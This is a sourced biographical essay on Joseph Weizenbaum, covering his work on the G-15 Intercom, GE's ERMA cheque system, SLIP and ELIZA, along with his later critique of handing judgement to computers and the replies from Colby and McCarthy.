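# Joseph Weizenbaum: from Berlin refugee to MIT critic of artificial intelligence

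## From Berlin to General Electric, 1923–1963

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-born American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and that many people regard as the first chatbot. He then spent more than thirty years arguing that people should never hand certain decisions to computers. In *Gedenkrede zur Erinnerung an Joseph Weizenbaum*, a memorial speech in Hamburg, Brunnstein (2008) called Weizenbaum's book on the subject, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a standard work in the training of computer scientists.

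### Berlin, Detroit and Wayne University

Weizenbaum was the second son of a Jewish furrier in Berlin. In 1934 his secondary school, the Luisenstädtisches Realgymnasium, expelled him under the Nazi race laws, and the family soon left for the United States and settled in Detroit. Brunnstein dates the move to 1935. *Professor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in The Independent by the computing historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, and *MIT Recently Processed the Joseph Weizenbaum Archives and Susan Hockfield Papers*, a CHSTM notice about his papers, both give 1936. Weizenbaum's own recollection supports 1936. In *GE Computer Department Reunion* (1994), an interview with the computing historian J.A.N. Lee and Caroline Cagle, he said that he came to America at thirteen, and he turned thirteen on 8 January 1936.

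He enrolled in mathematics at Wayne University in Detroit in 1941 but left to serve as a meteorologist in the Army Air Corps, from 1942 to 1946 according to Brunnstein. He returned to Wayne and earned a bachelor's degree in 1948 and a master's in 1950. He worked on analog computers, which represent quantities physically, for example as voltages. Later he helped design and build a digital computer at the university, according to MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*. He left for the West Coast in 1953.

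Some biographies go directly from this point to General Electric (GE). IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum* says his career began there, but when Lee read him a similar sentence in 1994, Weizenbaum corrected it. He had worked for Computer Control Company, on a machine named TYPHOON, and then for Bendix Aviation before joining GE.

### The Bendix G-15 and Intercom

Weizenbaum recalled that programmers still moved from one project to the next, like journeymen. Bendix hired him because of the G-15, a small computer designed by Harry Huskey. Weizenbaum thought its design extremely clever but found the machine "impossible to program". Its memory was a rotating magnetic drum, so a program ran fast only if the programmer placed each instruction to come round just as the machine was ready for it. The machine's own code was also in base 16.

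Weizenbaum's solution was an interpreter called Intercom. The user wrote programs for an imaginary, simpler computer that worked in decimal, used one memory address per instruction and tracked the decimal point automatically. Intercom then carried out each instruction in turn on the real G-15, so an engineer could evaluate a formula without thinking about the drum. Lee (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of the General Electric Corporation Computer Department*, judged that people probably wrote more G-15 programs in Intercom 100, or its successor Intercom 1000, than in any other language. Weizenbaum worked on the 100 version and credited Huskey with guiding him.

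He did most of the work in Huskey's house in Berkeley, with the machine, a full set of drawings and some spare parts. One day the G-15 hummed but did nothing. He took readings all the way back to the drum and found no clock pulse, which baffled him because the hum had convinced him that the drum was turning. He eventually learned that the coupling between the motor and the drum had snapped. Bendix's people in Los Angeles told him to buy the parts at Sears.

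### ERMA

When that job ended, he answered an advertisement for ERMA (Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting), the cheque-processing system GE had contracted to build for Bank of America. He met Bob Johnson, one of the project's engineers, in a San Francisco hotel. "They didn't know what I was talking about and so they hired me," he wrote decades later to Barney Oldfield, the first general manager of GE's computer department.

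MIT News, The Independent and the IEEE Computer Society all say Weizenbaum started at GE in 1955, which is too early if he came for ERMA. In *General Electric Enters the Computer Business*, which also quotes Weizenbaum, Oldfield (1995) recalled that his superiors asked him to prepare a bid only in mid-December 1955, and that the section that won the contract had two employees. According to Lee, the bank's board accepted the bid on 9 April 1956. Weizenbaum himself guessed that it "must have been 1956", which fits the dates of the contract.

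Bank of America was overwhelmed by paperwork. Spicer (2023) notes in *ERMA Can Do It!* that an experienced bookkeeper could post about 245 accounts an hour, while the bank was gaining 23,000 accounts a month. In 1950 the bank had commissioned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to find a remedy, and SRI built a prototype. The bank's brochure from about 1955, which the Computer History Museum put online as *What is ERMA?* (2023), traces a single $19 cheque through the prototype.

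An operator typed the amount and dropped the cheque into a slot, where the machine read the account number from magnetic ink on the back. It looked up the balance, $459, on a magnetic drum and checked whether the customer had stopped payment or the bank had placed a hold on the money. Finding neither, it subtracted $19, wrote $440 back to the drum and stored the cheque's details temporarily until it could copy them to magnetic tape. If the cheque had overdrawn the account, a warning light would have come on and the machine would have rejected the entry unless the operator pressed an override key. Every evening a printer listed the day's activity, and once a month it printed the customer's statement from the tape. The paper cheques had to go back to their branches in account order, and sorting them took five passes through a sorter at 600 cheques a minute.

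As Weizenbaum remembered it, GE's first assignment was to make a production copy of this prototype. It had some 8,000 vacuum tubes and no program in the modern sense, since SRI's engineers had wired the procedure into the circuits. According to George Jacobi, a GE engineer whom Lee quotes, any change required soldering, and the drawings ran about two months behind the hardware. General Electric's *ERMA*, a sales manager's talk from the time of the contract, gives two further objections. The prototype was very complicated because it accepted cheques in random order and so had to keep all 50,000 balances accessible at once. Its fixed programs also prevented it from doing any other work.

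GE planned to start by running the cheques through the sorter once to divide them into ten batches, so that the computer would need only a tenth of the accounts in memory at a time. The computer would check each batch for cheques that the bank had to refuse. The sorter would then put the good ones into account order, and the system would record the day's transactions on a tape and later merge it with the tape for the month. The sales manager reckoned that this saved nearly 90 per cent of the memory.

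The GE team also wanted a stored program, one kept in the computer's memory, where programmers can rewrite it. SRI, which had a working prototype to defend, resisted. Jacobi argued for the change so persistently that SRI all but demanded his removal. He moved to Phoenix, but his side won. Most of the ERMA team were hardware people, so the stored-program machine created a need for a programmer, which Weizenbaum filled.

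Weizenbaum designed ERMA's instruction set, the basic operations from which programmers would build everything else, from scratch. When Henry Harold, the logic designer, resisted one of his requests, John Paivinen, who ran the hardware side, decided. One instruction was a sort that Weizenbaum called "tumbling" and programmers now call a bubble sort. It compares neighbours and swaps any pair that is out of order. Given 31, 12, 25, it swaps the first two to get 12, 31, 25, then the last two to get 12, 25, 31; a longer list takes repeated passes. Normally a programmer would write each comparison and swap as separate instructions, all of which the computer would have to fetch from memory. Since ERMA had to sort very often, Weizenbaum put the operation into the hardware. He considered this an early and successful example of the technique, though he admitted he did not know how much time it had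 saved.

The contract required the machine to be "internally decimal". In 1994 Weizenbaum still did not know what that meant, since the circuits had to be binary somewhere. Lee attributed the requirement to people's fear that converting sums of money into binary and back would cause errors in the cents. The finished machine stored its data in words of seven decimal characters, according to a 1961 survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in SMECC's *GE ERMA*.

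The cheque sorter worried Weizenbaum more, because he doubted that anyone could build it. Machines routinely sorted punched cards, which are stiff, flat and all one size, but cheques came in many sizes and might have spent a week in somebody's pocket or gone through the wash. Oldfield recalled that SRI's prototype sorter occasionally sprayed cheques around the room. National Cash Register (NCR) agreed to supply a better one with help from Pitney-Bowes, which had long experience of handling paper, and GE's engineers were to write the specification.

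They argued over it with NCR at a Palo Alto motel and got nowhere. Then, in Weizenbaum's telling, the presidents of the two companies walked in and announced that they had shaken hands on the deal. He was appalled, and wondered what would happen if NCR delivered a Rolls-Royce, also a very fine machine, and GE had to sign for it. Colleagues explained that the law would require a "workman-like product", meaning a sensible solution to the original problem, even where the contract left things out. He also remembered that Ralph Cordiner, GE's president, later crumpled a cheque, stepped on it and slipped it back into the stack, and that the sorter took it without trouble. Weizenbaum may have embellished some of this. Lee records in a footnote that Oldfield believed the GE man at the motel was probably the division's manager, Harold Strickland, or Oldfield himself, rather than Cordiner. The sorter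 did work, though, and by mid-1958 it was running almost flawlessly. The trouble came from a printer that produced wavy lines and tape drives that fell far short of their specification, though nobody had thought this equipment impossible.

Near the end of the project, Weizenbaum and Al Zipf of the bank reviewed the programs together, paying most attention to the routines that reconciled the accounts. GE installed the first system in San Jose on 28 December 1958.

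It is common to read that Weizenbaum designed the first computerized banking system. He claimed much less. In *GE Computer Department Reunion* he called Jay Levinthal "the architect of the system", the man who knew when the cheques would arrive, how long the machine had to deal with them and what had to happen to them afterwards. Bob Johnson apart, he thought Levinthal the most important person there. Oldfield likewise has Levinthal in charge of the systems group, and MIT News describes Weizenbaum only as a member of the team. He led the programming and designed the instruction set, which is a large share of a large machine, but the overall design was Levinthal's. (He later came to think that computers had preserved the banks as they were.)

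### List processing and SLIP

After ERMA, management seemed to have forgotten about the GE laboratory in Sunnyvale, and Weizenbaum had no task. He began to write his résumé, realized that it would only get him the same job again, and decided to work on whatever interested him. Stanford gave him a more or less honorary appointment and a place to sit. Control Data, a computer manufacturer hoping for Stanford's business, let him use a big machine on the hill behind the campus and never asked what he had done with the time. In these years he published a short article on making a computer appear intelligent (1962) and wrote SLIP, the Symmetric List Processor.

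SLIP dealt with a limitation of Fortran, the usual language for scientific programs. Fortran kept data in arrays, blocks of consecutive places in memory whose size the programmer fixed in advance. An array suits a table of measurements better than a sentence, because to insert a word the program has to move every later word along by one place, and there may be no room left. In list processing, the items can lie anywhere in memory, and each one stores the address of the next. Weizenbaum explained in *Symmetric list processor* that his lists were symmetric because each cell held links to both the cell before it and the cell after it.

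Suppose, in a simplified version, that a program has stored I AM SAD in cells 10, 11 and 12 and now needs to add VERY. It takes any free cell, say number 40, and adjusts the links:

| Cell | Word | Previous cell | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | I | none | 11 |
| 11 | AM | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | VERY | 11 | 12 |
| 12 | SAD | 40 | none |

The program has added VERY without moving any other word. It filled in one new cell and changed two existing links, the one forward from AM and the one back from SAD. Because links run both ways, it can also step back from SAD to VERY without restarting from the beginning of the sentence.

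Others had used lists before him. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had built their IPL languages around them in the 1950s, for programs that proved theorems and played chess, and John McCarthy's Lisp did the same job more elegantly. Herbert Gelernter and colleagues had published a list-processing extension of Fortran in 1960. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, thinks it likely that Weizenbaum developed SLIP at about the same time and cited Gelernter mainly as a courtesy. The three-year gap between the two publications makes that hard to accept without further evidence.

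SLIP appealed to users largely for practical reasons. At most computer centres, users handed their programs to operators. A program in IPL-V needed its own system, so the operators had to take down the Fortran tapes, load the other system, run the job and then restore the Fortran tapes. Weizenbaum recalled that they did this between about one and three in the morning. If the program contained a mistake, the user came back the next day to only an error code and had to wait another night. SLIP was a collection of routines that an ordinary Fortran program could call, so operators could run jobs that used it alongside other Fortran jobs during the day.

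It also spared people from learning a new language. In a passage that Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that learning the technique became a matter of "adding to a vocabulary of an already assimilated language". He had written most of SLIP in Fortran, on top of a small set of machine-language routines, so other centres could adopt it without rewriting it from scratch. Larry Breed got it running at Stanford and Howard Sturgis at Berkeley. In the same paper Weizenbaum thanked Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who wanted to model neurosis on a computer, and Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He explained that some of SLIP's features came from trying to build a tool for behavioural scientists.

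Weizenbaum believed that SLIP first brought him to MIT's notice, and The Independent also attributes the job offer to it. Brunnstein dates the printed paper on SLIP to September 1963. MIT hired Weizenbaum that same year, so the paper alone is unlikely to have led to the offer, and people there had probably heard of the system already. He never fully understood why MIT hired him, and was sure it would not have admitted him as a student.

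Weizenbaum came to MIT in 1963 as a visiting associate professor, according to MIT News. The IEEE Computer Society gives 1964, and Shrager implies the same year in a footnote, but the university is the more reliable source on this point. He had tenure within four years.

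## ELIZA and three explanations of why its author became a critic

In 1963, the year Weizenbaum arrived, MIT launched Project MAC with a $2.2 million Pentagon grant, according to The Guardian (2023). The project developed time-sharing, in which one large computer responds quickly to many people at separate typewriter terminals. MIT's machine, an IBM 7094, could handle about 30 users at once, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025). A programmer could type a line, see what happened and try another, instead of waiting overnight to learn of a mistake. Weizenbaum later said that this let people "interact with the computer conversationally", and he wanted to know whether the conversation could be in English.

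The result was ELIZA, which he wrote in MAD, the main programming language on MIT's system, using SLIP to handle the lists. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* dates the work to 1964–1966, while a new history of the program follows its development from 1965 to 1968. He must have had a working version by September 1965, when the journal received his paper about it. He named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because users could teach it to speak better.

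### How ELIZA answered a sentence

ELIZA took its keywords and replies from a script, a set of rules that an author could edit without changing the program. Scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The script that became famous, DOCTOR, made ELIZA answer like a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample dialogue in which the user types, "I need some help, that much seems certain."

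The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its dictionary of keywords. "I" was a keyword, which the script replaced with "you" so that the reply would address the user. At the comma, ELIZA discarded the rest of the sentence, as it always did once it had found a keyword, leaving YOU NEED SOME HELP.

ELIZA then tried the patterns listed under "I". In the DOCTOR script, which Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* paper prints in full, the first of these is (0 YOU (* WANT NEED) 0). A zero matches any number of words, including none, and the inner brackets match either "want" or "need". The pattern split the sentence into four pieces:

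| Piece | Part of the pattern | Words it matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | YOU | YOU |
| 3 | WANT or NEED | NEED |
| 4 | 0 | SOME HELP |

The first reply template for this pattern is WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT 4. ELIZA replaced the number with the fourth piece and typed WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME HELP. It needed no information about what help is. When Lane and colleagues entered "i want a pony" into the restored program, its output was the same question about getting a pony. The pattern has six templates, and ELIZA used them all before repeating one.

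Some sentences contain several keywords, so the script could rank them. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", and ELIZA could output WHO IN PARTICULAR ARE YOU THINKING OF. Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. The highest-ranking keyword in DOCTOR is "computer", which could trigger the reply DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU.

If ELIZA found no keyword, it typed a filler such as PLEASE GO ON or returned to something the user had said earlier. At the end of the published dialogue, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this is connected with her boyfriend making her come to the session, which she had mentioned near the start. The program had saved an earlier sentence containing "my" and reused it because it found no keyword, though the reply looks like insight. In a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding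 by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers that any other continuity they had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion.

### The therapist's role and the users

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, so the programmer need not store any facts about boats. DOCTOR imitated the followers of Carl Rogers, who let the client lead the conversation. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes a 1984 interview in which Weizenbaum said that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender.

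He reported in 1966 that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. The next year he described how his secretary had asked to try the program. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

Neither paper gives any numbers, and the users had some encouragement. Weizenbaum explained that he told newcomers to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did, the replies quickly deteriorated. Still, the secretary's request is hard to explain as play-acting, since she wouldn't have needed privacy to pretend. People now use the term "Eliza effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of how it talks. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves,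 2025) points out that Alan Turing had noticed something similar in 1948, when he wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

### The code in the archive

Weizenbaum published the DOCTOR script but not the program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version in Lisp from the description in the paper, and it spread through universities on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A hobbyist magazine published a BASIC version in 1977. For about fifty years, AI researchers generally believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp.

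In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version of ELIZA, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers labelled "computer conversations". They found a printout of the original program with an early DOCTOR script, along with conversations that Weizenbaum had edited by hand. Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, copied most of the code by hand, wrote replacements for a few missing functions and traced one crash to a single wrong character. On 21 December 2024 they got ELIZA running on a simulated IBM 7094.

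Using the published script, they reproduced the 1966 dialogue except in two places, where the script relied on features that this version lacked. The printout is therefore not quite the program in the paper, but it is close enough to confirm that the paper described a working program. This version also has a bug that nobody had suspected. It crashes when given a sentence containing a number, such as "you are 999 today".

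The larger surprise was a teaching mode. If the user types a plus sign, ELIZA answers PLEASE INSTRUCT ME. The user can then add a rule, change a reply or alter a keyword's rank before returning to the conversation. Weizenbaum's paper mentions a "teacher" only in passing. *Inventing ELIZA*, a history that Shrager and seven co-authors published in July 2026, prints the recovered code beside scripts that had been missing for decades. Its publisher describes ELIZA as "a chatbot within a conversational programming environment", according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026).

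### Shock

The best-known explanation of Weizenbaum's turn against AI is his own. In 1976 he wrote that he had not realized that very short contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He said this discovery made him resolve to think about the relationship between people and computers. MIT News repeated this explanation in its obituary, writing that his shock at users opening their hearts to the program led him to think philosophically about AI and later to become its critic.

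The experts probably disturbed him more than the secretary did. Some psychiatrists hailed ELIZA as a first step towards automated psychotherapy, and some computer scientists thought it had solved the problem of making a machine understand language. They could have known better, because he had published how the program worked precisely so that it would not seem like magic. He told the historian Pamela McCorduck that "the real break" with his colleagues came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value, which he associated above all with Kenneth Colby. This explanation also accounts for why he wrote about people who mistook programs for minds rather than about missiles, which he might have chosen if the war alone had radicalized him.

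But Weizenbaum did not sound shocked at the time. When he first told the story of the secretary, he offered it as evidence of "the success with which the program maintains the illusion of understanding". He called DOCTOR "certainly fun". He wrote that therapy was not his field and that the work might conceivably lead to something useful. Colby was already proposing to use conversational programs with real patients, and Weizenbaum objected only that technical problems would delay this for a very long time. He later called the idea obscene, but he gave no sign of thinking so then.

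### Vietnam and MIT

Weizenbaum gave another account in an interview quoted by the Guardian. He said he became critical only when the civil rights movement, the Vietnam War and MIT's role in weapons development came together. "And once I started thinking along those lines, I couldn't stop," he said.

By 1969 MIT was getting more Pentagon money than any other American university. One of its projects was a system to steady helicopters so that machine-gunners could hit targets in the jungle below. The first page of Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* paper acknowledges support from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency under a Navy contract. At General Electric he had worked on a computer that launched missiles for the Navy. He later said it had never occurred to him then that he might come to regret the social effects of such work.

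On 4 March 1969 MIT students held a one-day "research stoppage" against the war and the university's part in it. Weizenbaum supported it and later joined street demonstrations. When students occupied the president's office in 1970, he served on the committee that was to discipline them. His daughter Miriam says he insisted on strict due process to drag out the proceedings until the students could graduate. Another daughter, Pm, recalls that he became so radical he "didn't really do much computer research at that point".

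His childhood made the matter more personal. Colleagues told him that if they did not do the work somebody else would, or that policy was the politicians' business. This reminded him of the scientists in Nazi Germany who had insisted that their work had nothing to do with politics. In 1995 he recalled having to ask himself whether he wanted "to play that kind of role". Miriam told Smithsonian magazine that he used to call MIT essentially a branch of the Defense Department. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* also links his criticism to his position as a refugee from Nazi Germany at the centre of a military and academic establishment.

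This account has the advantage of a definite date, and it fits both what he did and what he said. However, he made the statements long afterwards, and the details of his conduct come largely from his daughters' memories. Opposition to a war also does not by itself explain his argument about computer psychotherapy.

### Sceptical from the start

Both accounts are hard to reconcile with an article Weizenbaum published while he was still at General Electric. *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (1962) appeared in the trade magazine Datamation with the word "appear" in italics. It describes a simple method for playing gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five pieces in a row. Another programmer, R. C. Shepardson, had turned the method into a program. The program interested Weizenbaum because it could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

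Weizenbaum began with an idea from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI project. Observers tend to call a machine's behaviour intelligent until they understand it, when they feel a little cheated and call it merely mechanical. In a passage that Shrager reprints, Weizenbaum concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". He proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. He added that the programs with the highest IQs were those so complicated that their own programmers had lost track of them.

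The *ELIZA* paper opens with a milder version of the same thought. Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains a program plainly, "its magic crumbles away", and that few programs needed explaining more than his own. Later in the paper he raised a more serious concern, that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output and had to judge how far to believe it. ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and so perhaps the illusion of judgement that deserves belief. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He had submitted the paper more than three years before the research stoppage.

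Shrager builds on these passages to argue that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret machines, never a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration. The paper's full title calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, and Weizenbaum proposes experiments in the text. For example, a subject might believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, while the experimenter gradually made them worse to find out when the subject stopped believing it. Shrager also cites an unpublished outline from the MIT archive, signed by Weizenbaum, that describes further experiments. The outline starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

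Smithsonian magazine states that Weizenbaum wanted to demonstrate a technical capacity and at first had no interest in how people would react, but the proposed experiments make that hard to believe. Gonçalves has little sympathy for Weizenbaum and accuses him of co-opting Turing's test, but he agrees with Shrager that ELIZA continued from the 1962 article. He treats the two as successive steps in one inquiry into how easily computers mislead people. The writer Brian Merchant, whom Korducki interviewed for History.com, also calls ELIZA more a psychological experiment than a technological one.

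Later events support Shrager's case less well, because Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School did use ELIZA to study conversation, since it let them keep one side of an exchange constant, but at MIT it served mainly as a teaching aid. The recovered teaching mode fits a research platform, but it would be just as useful to a programmer who wanted to write scripts quickly.

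### What he believed in 1967

The 1967 paper is the best evidence of what Weizenbaum thought between ELIZA and the protests, and he did not write it as an opponent of AI. He had replaced the program with a new ELIZA that could calculate and remember, and he wanted it to reveal its misunderstandings rather than conceal them as DOCTOR had. In one example, a user supplies formulas for the areas of a circle and a sphere, says that a ball has a radius of 10 and asks for its area. The program has no definition of a ball, so it prompts the user to say whether it may assume that a ball is a circle. The user says no. The next prompt is whether a ball is a sphere, and when the user says yes, the program calculates the area as about 1,257. It can later reuse the fact that a ball is a sphere.

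Weizenbaum wrote that, by the ordinary test of whether a listener asks relevant questions and solves the problem, such programs "understood what they were being told". He also argued that nobody ever fully understands anybody else, because each of us brings a different life to the conversation. The Guardian takes this as an early sign of his distance from Minsky and the rest of the AI community. In the paper, however, the argument supports the claim that machines can understand. If people understand each other only well enough for some purpose, it is unfair to demand more of a computer. He wrote that a machine was no more handicapped with certain human ideas than he was, as a man, in trying to understand "female jealousy".

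In 1962 and 1966 Weizenbaum distrusted the impression that programs made on people, but he had not yet argued that there were things a computer ought never to do. In 1967 he seemed to be moving the other way. This counts against Shrager's suggestion that Weizenbaum built ELIZA because he already feared what AI might do to people. It also makes the political explanation of the timing the most convincing, because the moral argument appears in print only after the years of protest.

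Weizenbaum's shock is harder to date. He had proposed a formula for fooling observers in 1962, so he can hardly have been astonished in 1966 that a program fooled them. He may have been surprised by how little it took and how strongly people felt about it, which is roughly what the 1976 sentence claims. But his papers from the time suggest that he found the reactions interesting first and alarming later. This is consistent with the Guardian's account, which reports that the old questions about ELIZA began to trouble him more during the anti-war years, and that he came to see the experts' enthusiasm as "symptomatic of deeper problems" that had some connection with the war. On this reading, his politics changed how he interpreted the secretary's request.

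Private papers from 1966 to 1969 could settle much of this. A 1966 letter to Colby expressing disgust at computer therapy would make the story of the shock credible again, and would mean that Weizenbaum kept the 1967 paper calm out of politeness. If he wrote cheerfully about ELIZA in his letters until the spring of 1969, the political explanation becomes very strong. A firm date for the signed outline would help Shrager if it came before the first conversations with users, since Weizenbaum could then not have devised the experiments in response to them. Dated drafts of the 1976 book might show when he stopped presenting the story of the secretary as a success.

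## His case against handing judgement to computers, and his colleagues' replies

In 1972 Weizenbaum published the moral argument that is missing from the 1967 paper, after trying it out in a lecture in Germany. Brunnstein had brought him an invitation to speak at the founding of Hamburg University's computer science institute. Weizenbaum worried that his German was no longer good enough, but accepted when Brunnstein offered to translate the lecture. Brunnstein dates the lecture to autumn 1972, but he also says the newspaper Die Zeit printed it in January of that year, so autumn 1971 is more likely. He calls Die Zeit's headline, "Alptraum Computer" (Nightmare Computer), somewhat misleading, but Weizenbaum himself soon called technology "our nightmare" in the journal Science.

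### The Science article

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum began by mocking the usual essay on the subject, which praises computers, admits a few dangers and ends by asking for more research money. He thought the direct effects had been small so far, since airline reservation systems and computerized hospitals served mainly the affluent. He expected the side effects to matter more. The microscope, for example, had revealed microbes, which undermined the belief that disease was God's punishment and so helped to weaken the Church. He feared that computers would persuade people that they too were only machines.

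He thought this conclusion confused imitating something with explaining it. Colby had published a computer model of paranoia that behaved somewhat like a paranoid patient. Weizenbaum replied that a plain typewriter behaves somewhat like an autistic child, because one types a question and gets no response, yet nobody learns anything about autism from it.

The article then discussed programs that nobody understands. Two programs, Dendral in chemistry and Mathlab in mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so anyone who disputed a result could check it against the theory. Many government and military programs were "enormous patchworks" that teams had assembled over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. By then nobody knew all the rules by which such a system reached its results. Nobody dared to make substantial changes, which might stop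 it working, and too many people depended on it to give it up.

Officials continued to act on the output of the Pentagon's computer systems, and Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He thought people could not disagree with the Pentagon's systems in this way because the systems had no author.

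Weizenbaum spent 1973–74 away from MIT, at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Stanford and at Harvard. He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976.

### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum meant the book's argument to hold however capable computers became. He conceded in it that he could see "no way to put a bound on" the intelligence a computer might in principle attain, and he warned against declaring things impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do them. He later quoted both passages in his own defence in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976).

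Weizenbaum's case depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. *Joe and Eliza*, in Invention & Technology, summarizes his view that computers can decide between alternatives, but only people choose, using insight and the wisdom of their culture. For example, a cheque-processing system like ERMA can decide whether a cheque would overdraw an account just by comparing two numbers. But somebody had to choose the rule that the bank refuses such cheques, and an operator who overrides it for a particular customer is also choosing.

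Weizenbaum thought that people learn to choose by living among other people. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his remark that we learn some things "only as a consequence of having been treated as human beings". A computer would acquire its knowledge differently, so in some human affairs its intelligence would always be alien to ours. He was happy to let an automatic pilot fly an aeroplane, but he objected to letting a computer decide court cases. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum granted that a computer might reach correct verdicts, but thought it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept.

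The argument is weakest where it moves from "alien" to "forbidden". A patient may still want a machine to read their X-rays even if it does so in an alien way. Weizenbaum needs a further premise, that some people are owed a judge or helper who could have been in their place. He says nearly this about therapy, where he had thought it essential for the helper to share in the patient's experience of the problem. The premise is plausible for a therapist or a judge but much less so for a bank deciding on a loan, so the argument covers fewer cases than the book's tone suggests. On rereading the book, the historian Sarasin (2022) found it sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking.

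### What he ruled out

In the last chapter, Weizenbaum named two kinds of computer use to avoid. He called the first simply obscene. It included a proposal to connect an animal's brain to a computer, and any project that would replace human respect, understanding and love with a machine. He put computer psychotherapy in this group and rejected it as immoral whether or not it was feasible.

The second kind is uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Weizenbaum thought people should approach these with great caution, and only if they met a pressing need that could not be met another way. His example was speech recognition. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *And finally …*, lists his reasons: the technology might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and others might use it to monitor telephones. The lecturer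 adds that, despite Weizenbaum's objections, AI "is out there".

In the rest of the book, Weizenbaum tries to explain why able people build such things. One explanation is the compulsive programmer, whom he had already described in an essay (Weizenbaum, 1975). This programmer keeps altering a program he doesn't fully understand. Each change breaks another part, which gives him a reason to go on. If an administrator stops him, he sulks until he gets another chance to compute. Weizenbaum thought the attraction was power, which needs constant testing, and he connected it with the wish for certainty and control in science generally. The portrait is vivid, but Weizenbaum based it on what he saw around computer centres and didn't count how many programmers were like this.

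The other explanation is instrumental reason, which means looking for the best means to an end without asking whether the end is good. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, another slide from the University of St Andrews lecture, gives his example. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they offered the military a technical alternative, scattering landmines widely. Weizenbaum complained that they had meant to object to what the war was doing but had instead answered the question of how to fight it.

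### Colby, McCarthy and the Stanford reviews

Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) made a practical case for computer therapy in *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*. Mental hospitals were short of therapists, they wrote, and a time-sharing computer could handle "several hundred patients an hour". Therapists would help to design and run the system, and so reach more people. Colby saw nothing degrading in this, because he regarded a human therapist as an information processor who follows decision rules to reach certain goals. Weizenbaum wondered what a psychiatrist with this view could believe he was doing when he treated a patient.

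McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review that he reprinted in *Defending AI Research* as "An unreasonable book". He could see no objection to letting a computer practise psychotherapy if it cured people. He also thought words like "obscene" were dangerous because they had no clear limits. "When moralizing is both vehement and vague, it invites authoritarian abuse," he wrote. Somebody would have to decide which research was obscene, and he expected a priesthood to form around that power.

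Weizenbaum sent his answer to McCarthy on 16 April 1976, and the newsletter SIGART published it. He was angriest about McCarthy's repeated claim that the book came from "new left" ideology, and said that people had once used "pinko" for the same purpose. On therapy, he pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He argued that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from a patient to cut, but should still see a whole person, and that nobody should push the patient into seeing himself as an object. He feared that a machine therapist would do this.

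Weizenbaum replied to McCarthy's charge about authority by saying that people need no experts, and therefore no priesthood, to tell them what is right. This doesn't answer the charge. Colby wasn't asking an expert for permission, and he had reached the opposite conclusion from Weizenbaum about the same machine, so somebody would have to enforce a rule against such machines.

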